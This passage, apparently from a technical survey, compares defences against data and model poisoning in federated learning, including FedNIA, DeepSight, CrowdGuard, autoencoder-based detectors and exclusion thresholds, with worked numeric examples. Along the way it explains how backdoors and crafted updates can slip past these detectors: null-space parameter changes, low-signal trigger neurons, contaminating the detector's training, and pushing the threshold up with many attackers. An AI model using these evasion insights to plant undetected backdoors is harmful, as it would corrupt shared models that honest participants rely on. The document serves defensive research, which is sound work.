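$$\bar{a}(w + \Delta) \approx \bar{a}(w) + \bar{J}\,\Delta$$

where $\bar{J}$, the average Jacobian, is a table of how fast each activation changes with each parameter. Poisoned data push the parameters in a different direction from clean data. The Jacobian turns that difference into a difference in activations, and the autoencoder should then find the poisoned client's activations unfamiliar.

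The same formula shows which changes the method can miss. If $\bar{J}\Delta = 0$, the activations on noise do not change to first order, however much the model changes on other inputs. There are many such directions because $\bar{J}$ has one row per activation and one column per parameter, and networks have far more parameters than neurons. A digit classifier with 784 input pixels, 100 hidden neurons and ten outputs has 79,510 parameters but only 110 activations, so at least 79,400 independent directions of change leave all the averages unchanged to first order. Keeping the 100 responses separate would give the server 11,000 numbers instead of 110, but at least 68,510 directions would still go undetected to first order.

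A random change will almost never lie entirely in these directions, and an attacker who only poisons data has limited control over the direction of the resulting update. An attacker who alters the update itself can choose its direction. The Jacobian argument therefore supports FedNIA more as a defence against data poisoning than against model poisoning.

For neurons in the first layer, the blind spot has an exact form. A ReLU neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If each input $x$ is standard Gaussian noise, the neuron's average output is

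$$\mathbb{E}\,[\max(0,\ w \cdot x + b)] = \lVert w \rVert\, \varphi\!\left(\frac{b}{\lVert w \rVert}\right) + b\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\lVert w \rVert}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability. The result depends on the length of $w$ but not on its direction, and the direction determines which pattern the neuron detects. A neuron that responds to a trigger and one that responds to part of a handwritten 7 have the same average on noise if their weights are equally long and their biases are equal. Deeper layers reveal more, because their averages also depend on how the patterns in earlier layers overlap.

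A neuron with nine weights of 1 (a weight vector of length 3) and a bias of −6 fires when its nine input pixels sum to more than 6. A trigger that sets all nine pixels to 1 produces an output of 3. On noise, positive and negative pixels mostly cancel, and the sum exceeds 6 for only 2.3 percent of inputs. The average output on noise is about 0.025, less than a hundredth of the response to the trigger. In one out of ten draws of 100 noise inputs, the neuron never fires.

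Ordinary training can easily hide a signal of 0.025. A neuron with weights of the same length and no bias averages 1.20 on noise. If an honest client's training lengthens those weights by 3 percent, the average rises by 0.036. Testing with more noise inputs would give a more precise estimate of the trigger neuron's average, but would not make it easier to distinguish from changes caused by honest training.

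This neuron is an extreme case, since nothing else in the model has changed. Poisoned training usually leaves broader traces. For example, a client that trains on random labels produces a model that makes low-confidence predictions on all inputs, which probably also changes its response to noise. Only experiments can show whether such traces are strong enough to detect.

### FedNIA's experiments

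The first version, from February 2025, divided the data among clients at random and called the result non-IID, although a random split makes their data nearly alike. It also printed the exclusion rule with the inequality reversed, so code that followed the formula would have averaged the suspicious updates and dropped the others.

In one early experiment, all 100 clients were honest. On EMNIST, FedNIA learned more slowly than FedAvg at first but eventually reached about the same accuracy. Hallaji and colleagues attribute the delay to the autoencoder, which also needs time to train. On Fashion-MNIST, the two methods learned at similar speeds.

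The revised version uses a Dirichlet split with α = 0.5, so the clients' data differ. Fifty clients trained for 500 rounds on EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, and one to ten of them (2 to 20 percent) were malicious. The main attacks all poison the data, through altered samples, untargeted label flipping, label flipping aimed at one class, or backdoors. They do not test FedNIA against crafted updates such as those of ALIE. The split is also milder than the α = 0.1 at which the trimmed mean lost the most accuracy in the experiments of Khan and colleagues. Hallaji and colleagues say that FedNIA still needs testing on extremely imbalanced data.

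The differences between defences were significant in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack, with p-values from 0.00006 to 0.0016. These come from the Friedman test, which ranks the methods in each setting and checks whether the rankings agree more than chance would explain. The effect size, which is 0 when the rankings do not agree at all and 1 when they are identical, was between 0.71 and 0.97. FedNIA had the best total rank in every combination.

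The discussion of these rankings names seven methods: FedNIA, FedAvg, RFA (the geometric median of Pillutla and colleagues), FLAME (which combines clustering, clipping and noise) and three methods that clip updates or add noise to them. The printed statistics also fit seven methods compared in five settings. For example, an effect size of 0.84 would give a test statistic of 5 × 6 × 0.84 = 25.2 and a p-value of about 0.0003, as reported. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean therefore seem not to have been compared, so an operator cannot tell from the experiments whether FedNIA is better than either.

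A follow-up test compared the methods' rankings in pairs. It found no significant difference between FedNIA and RFA under backdoor attacks, or between FedNIA and FLAME under label flipping. RFA, which uses the geometric median, is much simpler than FedNIA because it needs no noise, autoencoder or threshold. An operator who worries mainly about backdoors therefore has no firm evidence here for choosing FedNIA over RFA.

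Ranks also don't show the size of a lead, because a method that wins by 0.1 percentage points gets the same rank as one that wins by 20. The five settings are probably five attacker shares, which would make them variations on one experiment rather than independent repeats.

Hallaji and colleagues describe the backdoors in the first version as so subtle that a single malicious client hardly affected the global model, even with FedAvg. If the revised experiments use similar backdoors, the setting with one malicious client in 50 cannot show much difference between defences.

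The paper's overall comparison averages accuracy under the other attacks with one minus the attack success rate under backdoors. This can give a poor model too high a score, because a model that never outputs the attacker's label scores 100 percent on the backdoor part even if all its other predictions are wrong. The results for each attack are more useful. In the first version, FedNIA's lead on EMNIST was clear under label flipping, where the other methods lost much of their accuracy as the number of attackers grew, but smaller under sample poisoning.

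### Comparing outputs on random inputs

An earlier method, *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), also runs client models on random inputs, but examines only their final predictions. It relies on the fact that training on many examples of one class makes a model slightly more likely to predict that class for any input, including noise. A backdoor attacker needs many examples with the target label, so the poisoned model should favour that label.

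The server measures this with 20,000 random inputs $s_1, \dots, s_R$. For each class $c$, it divides the probability $p_c$ that client $k$'s model gives by the probability that the global model gives, and averages the ratios:

$$D_{k,c} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{m=1}^{R} \frac{p_c(s_m;\, w_k)}{p_c(s_m;\, w_t)}$$

It repeats the calculation with three sets of random inputs. Suppose the global model typically gives three classes the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a client's model gives them 0.40, 0.24 and 0.36. The ratios are 0.8, 0.8 and 1.8, so the client probably trained on many examples of the third class.

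An honest client whose data contain mostly the third class would produce the same ratios. DeepSight therefore uses the ratios only to group clients that seem to have similar data. It combines these groups with two other groupings based on changes in the output layer, then applies a separate test to decide which groups to remove.

That test estimates how many classes a client trained on. Each class has its own output neuron, whose parameters change more if the client has many examples of the class. With 100 classes or more, the server counts the classes whose neurons changed at least a tenth as much as the one that changed most. With fewer classes, the cut-off is higher. The server treats a client as suspicious if its count is below half the median, and removes a whole group if at least a third of its members are suspicious. It then shortens any remaining update longer than the median and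 averages the remaining updates.

The test assumes that attackers train on less varied data than honest clients do. Rieger and colleagues argue that attackers can hardly avoid this, because mixing only a few poisoned examples into varied data produces a weak backdoor, which clipping and the honest majority suppress. Using many poisoned examples makes the data less varied, which the test can detect.

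In two large tests, DeepSight cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% without a defence to 0%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was the same as without an attack. One test used a model trained on Reddit posts to suggest the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000. The other used a model that detects attacks on household devices from their network traffic.

The tests of separate components are more informative about noise. When Rieger and colleagues removed outliers using only the probability ratios, they caught none of the malicious clients in the word-suggestion test. Honest users wrote about such different things that their models had little in common, while the poisoned models closely resembled one another, so the clustering classed the poisoned models as the normal group. The ratios also failed completely in a network-traffic test where attackers trained their models to imitate honest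 ratios, and in another where attackers used a very low learning rate. The full combination of signals caught every malicious client in all three cases.

FedNIA uses hidden layers as well as outputs, so these failures do not apply to it directly. But they show that a defense that relies only on a signal from random inputs, as FedNIA does, can fail when honest clients differ a lot or when attackers prepare for it.

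Clipping was essential to DeepSight's results too. In one experiment, the attackers tried to make the traffic detector ignore several types of malicious traffic at once. The table shows the backdoor's average success rate, in percent, across nine kinds of device.

| Traffic types in the backdoor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.0 | 80.3 | 48.2 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| Clipping only | 87.5 | 56.2 | 31.2 | 13.9 | 11.5 |
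| Removing clients only | 0.0 | 7.4 | 41.5 | 30.4 | 42.9 |
| Both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Simple backdoors make the attackers easy to detect, so removing clients works well and clipping adds little. Complex backdoors make the attackers' data look varied, so the detector misses most of the attackers. But these backdoors are also hard to plant, and removal and clipping together keep their success rate below about 1 percent. When only 5 percent of the attackers' training data were poisoned, the detector missed every malicious client, but clipping still kept the model from learning the backdoor.

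FedNIA takes a plain average of the surviving updates without limiting their length. An operator could clip them to the median length with very little extra computation and no test data. No published experiment cited here measures how much clipping would help FedNIA, but it would at least reduce the damage from an attacker that the autoencoder misses.

DeepSight spends most of its running time on the random inputs. Checking 100 word-suggestion models with 20 million parameters each took about six minutes, and computing the probability ratios took 5.7 of those minutes. The code ran the models one after another, so a server with several processors could be much faster.

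### Checking hidden layers on real data

*CrowdGuard*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, rejects random inputs because they "do not produce meaningful predictions". This objection is weaker than it sounds, because DeepSight and FedNIA need only differences between models on noise, not correct predictions. The more serious problem is that noise may not activate the neurons that matter.

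CrowdGuard therefore has the server send every client's model to the other clients. Each client runs the models it receives on its own examples inside a secure enclave and records the output of every layer. For each layer, the validating client measures how much each model's output differs from the global model's, in both distance and angle. It divides each measurement by the same figure for its own model, which it assumes to be honest, then subtracts one and squares the result, keeping the sign. If the validator's own model differs from the global model by 2.0 and two other models differ by 2.2 and 3.0, the ratios are 1.1 and 1.5 and the final values are 0.01 and 0.25, so a modest difference between the two models becomes a 25-fold one.

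The validator reduces these values to one number per model and uses statistical tests to check whether the models above and below the median are spread in the same way. If they aren't, it splits the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as poisoned and tests the rest again. Repeating this lets it find several backdoors in one round. The server then clusters the validators' votes, discards the smaller cluster and adopts the most common set of votes in the larger one.

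In the main experiment, nine of 20 clients tried to plant a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model, and the clients' data differed sharply. The comparison covers a single round, and all figures are percentages.

| Defence | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| Median | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Krum | 100.0 | 63.8 |
| CrowdGuard | 0.0 | 62.0 |

The median stopped the backdoor only by reducing the model's accuracy to that of random guessing among ten classes. CrowdGuard identified every malicious client and excluded no honest one. It did the same in almost every other test, including one with 49 malicious clients out of 100. It also worked when each client had examples of only one class. DeepSight's detector fails in that case because the honest clients' data are no more varied than the attackers'. However, in a test by Rieger and colleagues, DeepSight's other safeguards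 still blocked the backdoor.

These perfect results deserve some caution because they come from two small image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The one exception was the first round of training from a random model. According to the text of *CrowdGuard*, the defence accepted every model in that round, including the poisoned ones, but the results table lists a false-positive rate of 100 percent and no missed attackers, which would mean it rejected them all. Either way, the backdoor did not take hold.

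Real data can also fail to reveal a backdoor. The nine-pixel neuron from the earlier example outputs exactly zero on any image where those pixels are black, as corner pixels usually are in images of handwritten digits, but it fires occasionally on noise. *CrowdGuard* relies on the argument that an attacker cannot add a backdoor without changing how some neurons respond to ordinary inputs. This is plausible when the backdoor comes from training, since the neuron that now detects the trigger probably responded to other features before. It is less certain when the attacker edits the parameters directly and picks a neuron that did almost nothing.

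A less disputable advantage over noise is that an attacker cannot test a poisoned model on other clients' private data before sending it, whereas it can generate Gaussian noise as easily as the server can. However, CrowdGuard needs secure enclaves on the server and on every validating client, and each validator must download and run all the models. Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds inside an enclave and 12.8 seconds on an ordinary GPU. That is a small burden for a group of hospitals, but a phone network would have to use a sample of clients as validators, and a small sample can have a malicious majority, just as a small training round can.

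## Scoring updates with an autoencoder

CrowdGuard tests client models on real data, but it needs secure enclaves and other clients' help. With an autoencoder-based detector, the server can work alone. The designer has to choose what the autoencoder takes as input and where it learns what is normal. FedNIA's autoencoder, for instance, takes the activations that models produce when given noise, and it learns what is normal from the global model. Most other designs use either a sample of each client's parameters or its model's response to real images, and the second option requires the server to have such images.

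### Reading the parameters

Li and colleagues built their 2019 detector for an image classifier with far too many parameters to feed into an autoencoder. The server therefore randomly samples 3,000 weights from the last convolutional layer, about a third of that layer. The autoencoder passes them through hidden layers of 64, 32, 32 and 64 neurons and outputs a reconstruction of all 3,000. It is trained on updates from before detection began, so the server needs no images.

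The detector can exclude clients whose score is above the round's average, or it can give them less weight. For the weighting, client $k$ with reconstruction error $\mathrm{Err}_k$ gets an anomaly score $A_k$ and a weight $\alpha_k$:

$$A_k = \frac{1 + \mathrm{Err}_k}{1 + \min_j \mathrm{Err}_j} \qquad\qquad \alpha_k = \frac{n_k A_k^{-L}}{\sum_j n_j A_j^{-L}}$$

Here $n_k$ is the client's number of examples, and Li and colleagues set $L = 2$. The 1s in the formula make the result depend on the scale of the errors. If the lowest error is 0.01 and an attacker's is 0.2, the attacker keeps 71 percent of its normal weight relative to the best client, although its error is 20 times as large. If the attacker's error is 4, the attacker keeps only 4 percent. An operator who uses this formula should first rescale the errors so that typical values are not far below 1.

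The experiment used FEMNIST, with 20 writers as clients in each round and 30 percent of them abnormal. The abnormal clients reversed the signs of their weights, added random noise or trained to increase the loss. Excluding clients based on their scores gave almost the same accuracy as FedAvg without attackers. Under sign-flipping, the model's accuracy was at least 10 percent higher with the detector than with the geometric median, the best of the robust rules tested. But most of this classifier's parameters are in a later, fully connected layer that isn't part of the autoencoder's input, so an attacker who changed only that layer would get a normal score.

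In 2020, Li and colleagues replaced the earlier updates with a cleaner source. The server trains the same kind of model on public data and saves a sample of its weights after every step, and a variational autoencoder learns from these samples. This central model should probably start from the same parameters as the federated one, because parameters from different starting points are hard to compare.

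The 2020 experiments used MNIST, FEMNIST and Sentiment140, a collection of tweets in which each user is a client. Each round included 100 clients. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of attackers caught with the share of flagged clients that are malicious. It is 1 when every attacker is caught and no honest client is flagged.

| Attack | MNIST | FEMNIST | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|---|
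| Backdoor | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Reversed signs | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.87 with 30 attackers could mean that the detector missed about seven attackers per round, or that it caught all 30 but also excluded about nine honest clients.

The method also had the best accuracy of those tested when 50 of the 100 clients sent noise or reversed updates. No rule that uses only the updates can guarantee good accuracy when half the clients are malicious, but this method also used public data to learn what is normal. Those data were unusually informative because they were the test sets of the same three datasets. Li and colleagues argue that an operator needs public data anyway to design the network. Even so, a server with such data only partly meets the condition of having no test set, and it could also run FLTrust.

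### Plain and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder can detect anomalies only if it cannot rebuild everything. The earlier toy autoencoder, trained on the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), compressed each pair into one number, so it rebuilt the sign-flipped pair (2, −4) badly, with a squared error of 12.8. If its code held two numbers, it could learn to copy both and would then rebuild the sign-flipped pair with an error of 0. Large networks can come close to copying in less obvious ways, so showing that an autoencoder is a good detector requires a high error on abnormal data as well as a low error on normal data.

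A variational autoencoder limits copying by making the code noisy and charging for the information in it. The encoder produces a normal distribution for each input instead of a single code, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard normal one, and $\beta$ sets the price. The network uses part of the code only if the reduction in error is worth that price.

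In the toy example, the training pairs vary in only one direction, so a linear variational autoencoder with $\beta = 1$ gains nothing from a second code number. Even with room for two numbers, it gives the sign-flipped pair an error of about 14. It also detects unusual size, unlike the plain version, which gave (20, 40) an error of 0. The variational version rebuilds only 85 percent of an input's distance from the average pair, (2, 4), so the error is just 0.11 for (3, 6) but 36 for (20, 40).

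### Reading activations on real images

Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, in *FedCAM*, moved the autoencoder from parameters to activations. Their server holds a small set of labelled images, which serve as probe inputs. Before federated training begins, it prepares the detector:

1. It trains a copy of the model on the probe images and saves the copy after every pass through them.
2. It runs each saved copy on the images and records the activations of the second-to-last layer.
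3. It subtracts the geometric median of these activations, so that only deviations from it remain.
4. It trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the deviations. Conditional means that the encoder and decoder also receive the label of each image.

In every round, the server runs the clients' models on the same images and subtracts the geometric median of that round's activations from each client's activations. It then scores each client by its mean squared reconstruction error and drops clients with above-average scores.

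The label lets the autoencoder learn a different normal pattern for each class. Activations that are normal for an image of a 3 can then produce a high error for an image of an 8. Bellafqira and colleagues attribute most of the backdoor detection to the autoencoder and its labels, and the detection of untargeted attacks to subtracting the median.

The FedCAM experiments used MNIST with 1,000 clients, 50 of them in each round, and a server that held 100 test images. Either 10 or 30 percent of clients were malicious. FedCAM kept accuracy close to the level without attacks when attackers sent noise, reversed updates or identical values. It also stopped a backdoor that changed 8s to 3s. However, the backdoor's trigger was a conspicuous white square covering 13 percent of the image, and all clients had similar data.

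The only competing defence was FedCVAE, which samples parameters, subtracts their geometric median and feeds the result to an untrained autoencoder. An input near zero gives an error near zero, so the score roughly measures distance from the median. FedCVAE needs no data, but it did not reliably stop the backdoor.

The results were very different when clients had different data. *FedCLEAN* (Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux, 2025) tested both methods with 100 clients, half of them in each round, and 30 percent attackers. In one split of MNIST, each client had only two digits and between about 40 and several hundred examples. The table also includes FLEDGE, which combines cosine similarity with clustering. All figures are percentages.

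| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, sign-flipping | Accuracy, updates enlarged tenfold | Attackers missed, sign-flipping | Honest clients excluded, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 11.3 | 12.0 | – | – |
| FedCVAE | 80.8 | 18.7 | 50.2 | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| FedCAM | 93.0 | 11.3 | 92.8 | 50.6 | 48.0 |
| FLEDGE | 93.3 | 92.0 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| FedCLEAN | 93.7 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

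Under sign-flipping, FedCAM missed half of the attackers and excluded 47 percent of the honest clients, which is about as accurate as excluding half of the clients at random. According to Ben Ghali and colleagues, honest clients with unusual data differed so much from what FedCAM's autoencoder was trained on that its errors for them resembled its errors for attackers.

### What FedCLEAN changed

FedCLEAN keeps FedCAM's basic design but trains the autoencoder on more stable activations. Activations change a lot at the start of training, so the server discards those from the first ten passes through its probe images and uses those from the next ten. FedCLEAN also looks for a gap between the clients' errors instead of using their average as the cut-off.

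Another change deals with posterior collapse, in which a variational autoencoder stops using its code. The deviations that FedCLEAN feeds to the autoencoder are small, so reconstructing them more accurately reduces the error very little. Suppose a normally distributed feature has a variance of 0.04. An autoencoder that ignores its input and always returns the average has a mean squared error of 0.04. Lowering the error to 0.01 reduces the loss by 0.03, but requires a code with a divergence of at least 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, the divergence outweighs the reduction in error, so the autoencoder learns to ignore its input.

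A collapsed autoencoder returns the same output for every client, apart from differences due to the image labels. Its error then measures only how far a client is from a fixed average, a distance the server could calculate without an autoencoder. Honest clients with unusual data would look suspicious again.

Ben Ghali and colleagues start with $\beta = 0$ for ten training passes, so the network first learns to rebuild its inputs, and then raise $\beta$ to 0.5. In the example, using the code would still add 0.35 to the loss and remove only 0.03, so longer training could bring the collapse back. An operator can check for this by giving the trained autoencoder two very different inputs with the same label and comparing the outputs.

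In every test with attackers, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FedCLEAN detected all the attackers and excluded no honest clients. Without attackers, it excluded fewer than 1 percent of honest clients. These results are impressive, but accuracy was less steady than detection. When attackers added noise in the two-digit split of MNIST, FedCLEAN reached 84.9 percent accuracy, almost nine points below its result without attackers, even though it made no detection errors. Ben Ghali and colleagues attribute such gaps to the random division of data between clients. If that is right, differences of a few points in these tests are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

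They did not test backdoors, which they consider very hard to plant when clients' data differ. The CrowdGuard experiment contradicts this, at least for a large group of attackers, because its backdoor worked when no defense was used.

FedCAM and FedCLEAN only partly do without a central test set. FedCAM's server holds 100 labelled images and FedCLEAN's holds 250, all from the same test set that measures the final model. FLTrust needs only about 100 examples, yet neither paper compares its method with FLTrust. Random noise could not simply replace the images, because the server needs labels to train its copy of the model and to condition the autoencoder.

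Fed-LSAE also reads the second-to-last layer, but compares models by centered kernel alignment. This measures whether two models consider the same inputs similar to one another. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of the two models' activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's average. In its linear form, the alignment is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

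where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1. It stays at 1 if one model has the same neurons in a different order, which is useful for comparing networks that trained separately. It also stays at 1 if a client doubles all its activations, so the measure cannot detect an attack that only changes their scale.

### Reading heat maps

*A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents LayerCAM-AE, which runs each client's model on one image from the test set and makes a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the prediction. An autoencoder then reconstructs the heat maps.

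The map comes from the last convolutional layer, which consists of several channels, each a grid of activations. Let $A^m_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $m$ at position $(i, j)$, and let $g^m_{ij}$ be the gradient of the class score with respect to it, meaning how fast the score rises with that activation. The LayerCAM heat map is

$$M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_m \max(0,\ g^m_{ij})\, A^m_{ij}\Big)$$

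*GradCAM-AE* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the older Grad-CAM formula, which averages each channel's gradient over all positions before multiplying it by the activations. This can produce an empty map. Suppose a channel has activations of 2 and 0.5 at two positions, with gradients of 1 and −1.2. The average gradient is −0.1, so both products are negative and Grad-CAM sets them to zero. LayerCAM uses each position's own gradient and returns 2 and 0.

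Empty maps can cause the detector to flag honest clients with unusual data as attackers. When clients' data differed widely (α = 0.1), Grad-CAM produced empty maps for four of 21 honest clients in one round, and the detector wrongly flagged all four. In the GradCAM-AE experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.60 at α = 0.1 and 0.83 at α = 0.5.

In both methods, the autoencoder trains from scratch in every round on the maps of all participating clients. The server flags a client if its error exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations. Every third round, the server removes the clients it flagged at least twice in the last three rounds. Both papers print this voting rule with the inequality reversed, so code following the formula would keep the suspicious clients and remove the others.

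These methods need less real data than FedCAM because one image is enough to make the maps, but they still take that image from the test set. An operator should also check the size of the maps. A standard ResNet-50, one of the networks in the experiments, shrinks an image 32-fold in each direction by its last convolutional layer. The heat map for a 32 × 32 image would therefore be a single number unless the server enlarged the image first.

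### How LayerCAM-AE achieved perfect detection

In all eight main tests, LayerCAM-AE caught every attacker and flagged no honest client. The tests covered every combination of two datasets (CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers), two networks, and data that was either similar or different across clients. Each test had 21 honest clients and three attackers over 100 rounds, so the detector correctly classified 2,100 honest and 300 malicious updates per test. That cannot be luck, but several features of the tests made detection easier.

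All eight tests used the same untargeted attack. The attackers observed the honest updates and crafted their own to do as much damage as possible while staying close to the global model. They therefore designed the attack to evade defences that measure distance, without accounting for heat maps.

Three of the competing defences analyse the parameters directly, and they did very badly:

| Defence | Attackers caught | Honest clients flagged |
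|---|---|---|
| AUROR (clustering) | 1–6% | 15–18% |
| Multi-Krum | 6–10% | 13% |
| FAA-DL (support vector machine) | 70–78% | 68–79% |
| Krum applied to the heat maps | 34–100% | 0–10% |
| LayerCAM-AE | 100% | 0% |

Picking three of the 24 clients at random would catch 12.5 percent of the attackers, which is better than AUROR or Multi-Krum managed. FAA-DL flagged honest clients about as often as malicious ones. Beating these three shows that heat maps contain information that parameter distances don't, but it is little evidence that the autoencoder itself helps. Krum on the same heat maps is a better comparison for that. It caught at least 91 percent of attackers in three of the eight tests but only 34 percent in its worst, so the autoencoder does seem to help when clients differ.

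In one test with very different clients, the average error was 0.214 for each of the three attackers and at most 0.007 for every honest client. With a 30-fold gap, almost any threshold between these values would separate the two groups. The attackers' matching errors also suggest that they sent nearly the same model. Attackers who varied their models, or checked their heat maps before sending them, might not produce such a large gap.

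The GradCAM-AE tests covered more attacks, and most tests had two attackers among 20 clients. The detector caught all attackers using the crafted updates from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, and 98.5 percent of those using MPAF, which enlarges malicious updates. It caught 95.5 percent of attackers when they changed only 20 percent of their parameters. Its accuracy was about 0.7 higher than FLTrust's under the attack that stays close to honest updates.

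Zheng and colleagues left backdoors to future work. They expect backdoored models to produce unusual heat maps, but the server's image contains no trigger. The perfect scores are therefore good evidence that the method detects one kind of untargeted attack by one client in eight, but not that it detects backdoors.

### Where "normal" comes from

An autoencoder learns whatever its training data has in common, so the source of that data matters as much as the kind of input the autoencoder takes. The table compares the methods discussed so far.

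| Method | Autoencoder reads | Learns "normal" from | Real data on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | 3,000 sampled weights | earlier client updates | none |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | sampled weights | a model trained on public data | a public dataset |
| FedCAM | activations | a model trained on probe images | 100 labelled images |
| FedCLEAN | activations | a model trained on probe images | 250 labelled images |
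| LayerCAM-AE, GradCAM-AE | heat maps | all clients' maps in the current round | one image at a time |
| FedNIA | activations on noise | the global model | none |

Training the autoencoder on the server's own data prevents attackers from tampering with what it learns from. Some methods train it on client updates instead, which requires no server data, but if some of those updates are poisoned, the autoencoder may learn to reconstruct them too.

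For example, suppose each update has two parameters and the autoencoder must compress it into one number. Four honest clients send (1, 0), four send (−1, 0), and two attackers send (0, 3). If the autoencoder stores the first parameter, it reconstructs the honest updates exactly and has a squared error of 9 on each attacker's update, or 18 in total. If it stores the second parameter, it reconstructs the attackers' updates exactly and has a squared error of 1 on each honest update, or 8 in total. Training minimises the total error, so the autoencoder stores the second parameter, which makes the eight honest clients look abnormal and the two attackers look normal.

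If the attackers send (0, 1.5) instead, their total error under the first code is only 4.5, so the code stores the first parameter and the detector catches both attackers. A contaminated autoencoder can catch a moderate attack and miss a stronger one. Clipping every update to the median length before training prevents the miss in this example, because it shortens the attackers' updates to (0, 1).

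The heat-map methods have this weakness in principle. Zheng and colleagues say in *GradCAM-AE* that the autoencoder trains on both normal and malicious maps, yet they expect high errors for malicious maps, reasoning that the autoencoder has not learned their patterns. They also count 200 training passes over 20 maps as 4,000 maps and conclude that the autoencoder does not overfit, but repeating the same 20 maps adds no new information.

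The hidden layer has 128 neurons. Any 20 maps span at most 20 dimensions, so a linear autoencoder of that width could rebuild all 20 perfectly, including the malicious ones. The detector probably works because training stops before that happens. In 200 passes, the network learns what the many honest maps have in common but not the details of a few unusual ones. If so, the number of training passes affects security, and longer training could make the detector worse.

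More attackers would also make their maps easier to learn. With 12 attackers out of 24, LayerCAM-AE's accuracy was at most about 8 points lower than with three attackers. But when half of the maps are malicious, the autoencoder's training has no way to distinguish the normal half. LayerCAM-AE must have succeeded in that test because the malicious maps were harder to rebuild, and another attack might produce maps that aren't.

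### Selecting a clean set first

One remedy is to choose some updates that are probably honest and train the autoencoder only on those. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks*, do this for mobile base stations that learn when to switch themselves off to save energy. The server needs no data of its own. It first measures how far each client's parameters $w^k$ are from the previous global model $w_t$, and then how much that distance differs from the other clients' distances on average:

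$$G_k = \lVert w^k - w_t \rVert \qquad\qquad D_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lvert G_k - G_j \rvert$$

The few clients with the smallest $D_k$ form the reliable set. The server trains the autoencoder on their parameters, uses it to score every client, and drops those whose error is above average. In the ten-client example, $D_k$ is 0.4 for each honest client and 1.6 for each attacker, so the attackers stay out of the reliable set.

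However, this selection compares only the lengths of the updates, not their directions. If honest clients change the model by (3, 4) and (4, 3), an attacker's update of (−3, −4) also has length 5 and looks just as reliable. Comparing the updates themselves, as Krum does, would avoid this mistake.

The experiment simulated 20 base stations with different numbers of users and amounts of traffic. When five of them trained on poisoned data, the autoencoder restored performance almost completely. It did less well against three attackers who trained their models to do damage while staying close to the global model. Without a defence, this attack reduced the network's throughput by 69 percent and its energy efficiency by 80 percent. With the autoencoder, throughput recovered to 81 percent of its normal level and energy efficiency to 82 percent, compared with at most 75 and 72 percent for Krum.

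A different defence in the same paper restored at least 94 percent of normal energy efficiency under this attack. Each base station keeps its own model and learns from the global one only if their outputs on local data are similar. This protects honest clients without identifying attackers, but it requires changes to the client software.

Huang (2025), in *Anomaly Detection and Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning*, uses one variational autoencoder to select the updates that train another. The first trains on all client updates, and the server keeps a chosen percentage with the lowest errors. The second trains on this cleaner set and scores incoming updates. Its codes follow a truncated normal distribution, which has its tails cut off, to give a more stable representation of normal updates. The method needs neither labelled examples nor updates known to be clean.

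On MNIST, with clients that had different data, Huang found that the two-stage method outperformed the baseline under sign-flipping and added noise. Both attacks change updates conspicuously, which makes the initial selection easier, but it can still include malicious updates. In the ten-client example with attackers at (0, 3), the attackers have the lowest errors when the code is a single number, so the server would keep them first and train the second autoencoder partly on their updates. The operator also has to decide what percentage to keep. If 30 percent of clients are malicious, keeping more than 70 percent is certain to include some of them, and keeping very few may leave out honest clients with rare data.

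## Setting the exclusion threshold

Huang's method needs a percentage of updates to keep, and every other detector also needs a threshold for excluding updates based on their scores. Many detectors compute this threshold from the current round's errors, which include the attackers' errors, so the attackers influence the threshold.

### The mean plus λ standard deviations

FedNIA excludes every client whose reconstruction error is above

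$$\tau = \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all clients' errors in the round, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\lambda$ is a multiple that the operator chooses. Hallaji and colleagues use λ = 2. Li and colleagues (2020) and Bellafqira and colleagues use the mean alone, which amounts to λ = 0.

Suppose a round has 50 clients, every honest client has an error of 1 and every attacker has an error of 3. The score separates the two groups perfectly, but with λ = 2 the rule works only if there are few attackers:

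| Attackers among 50 clients | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 5 |
| 9 | 1.36 | 0.77 | 2.90 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 3.00 | 0 |
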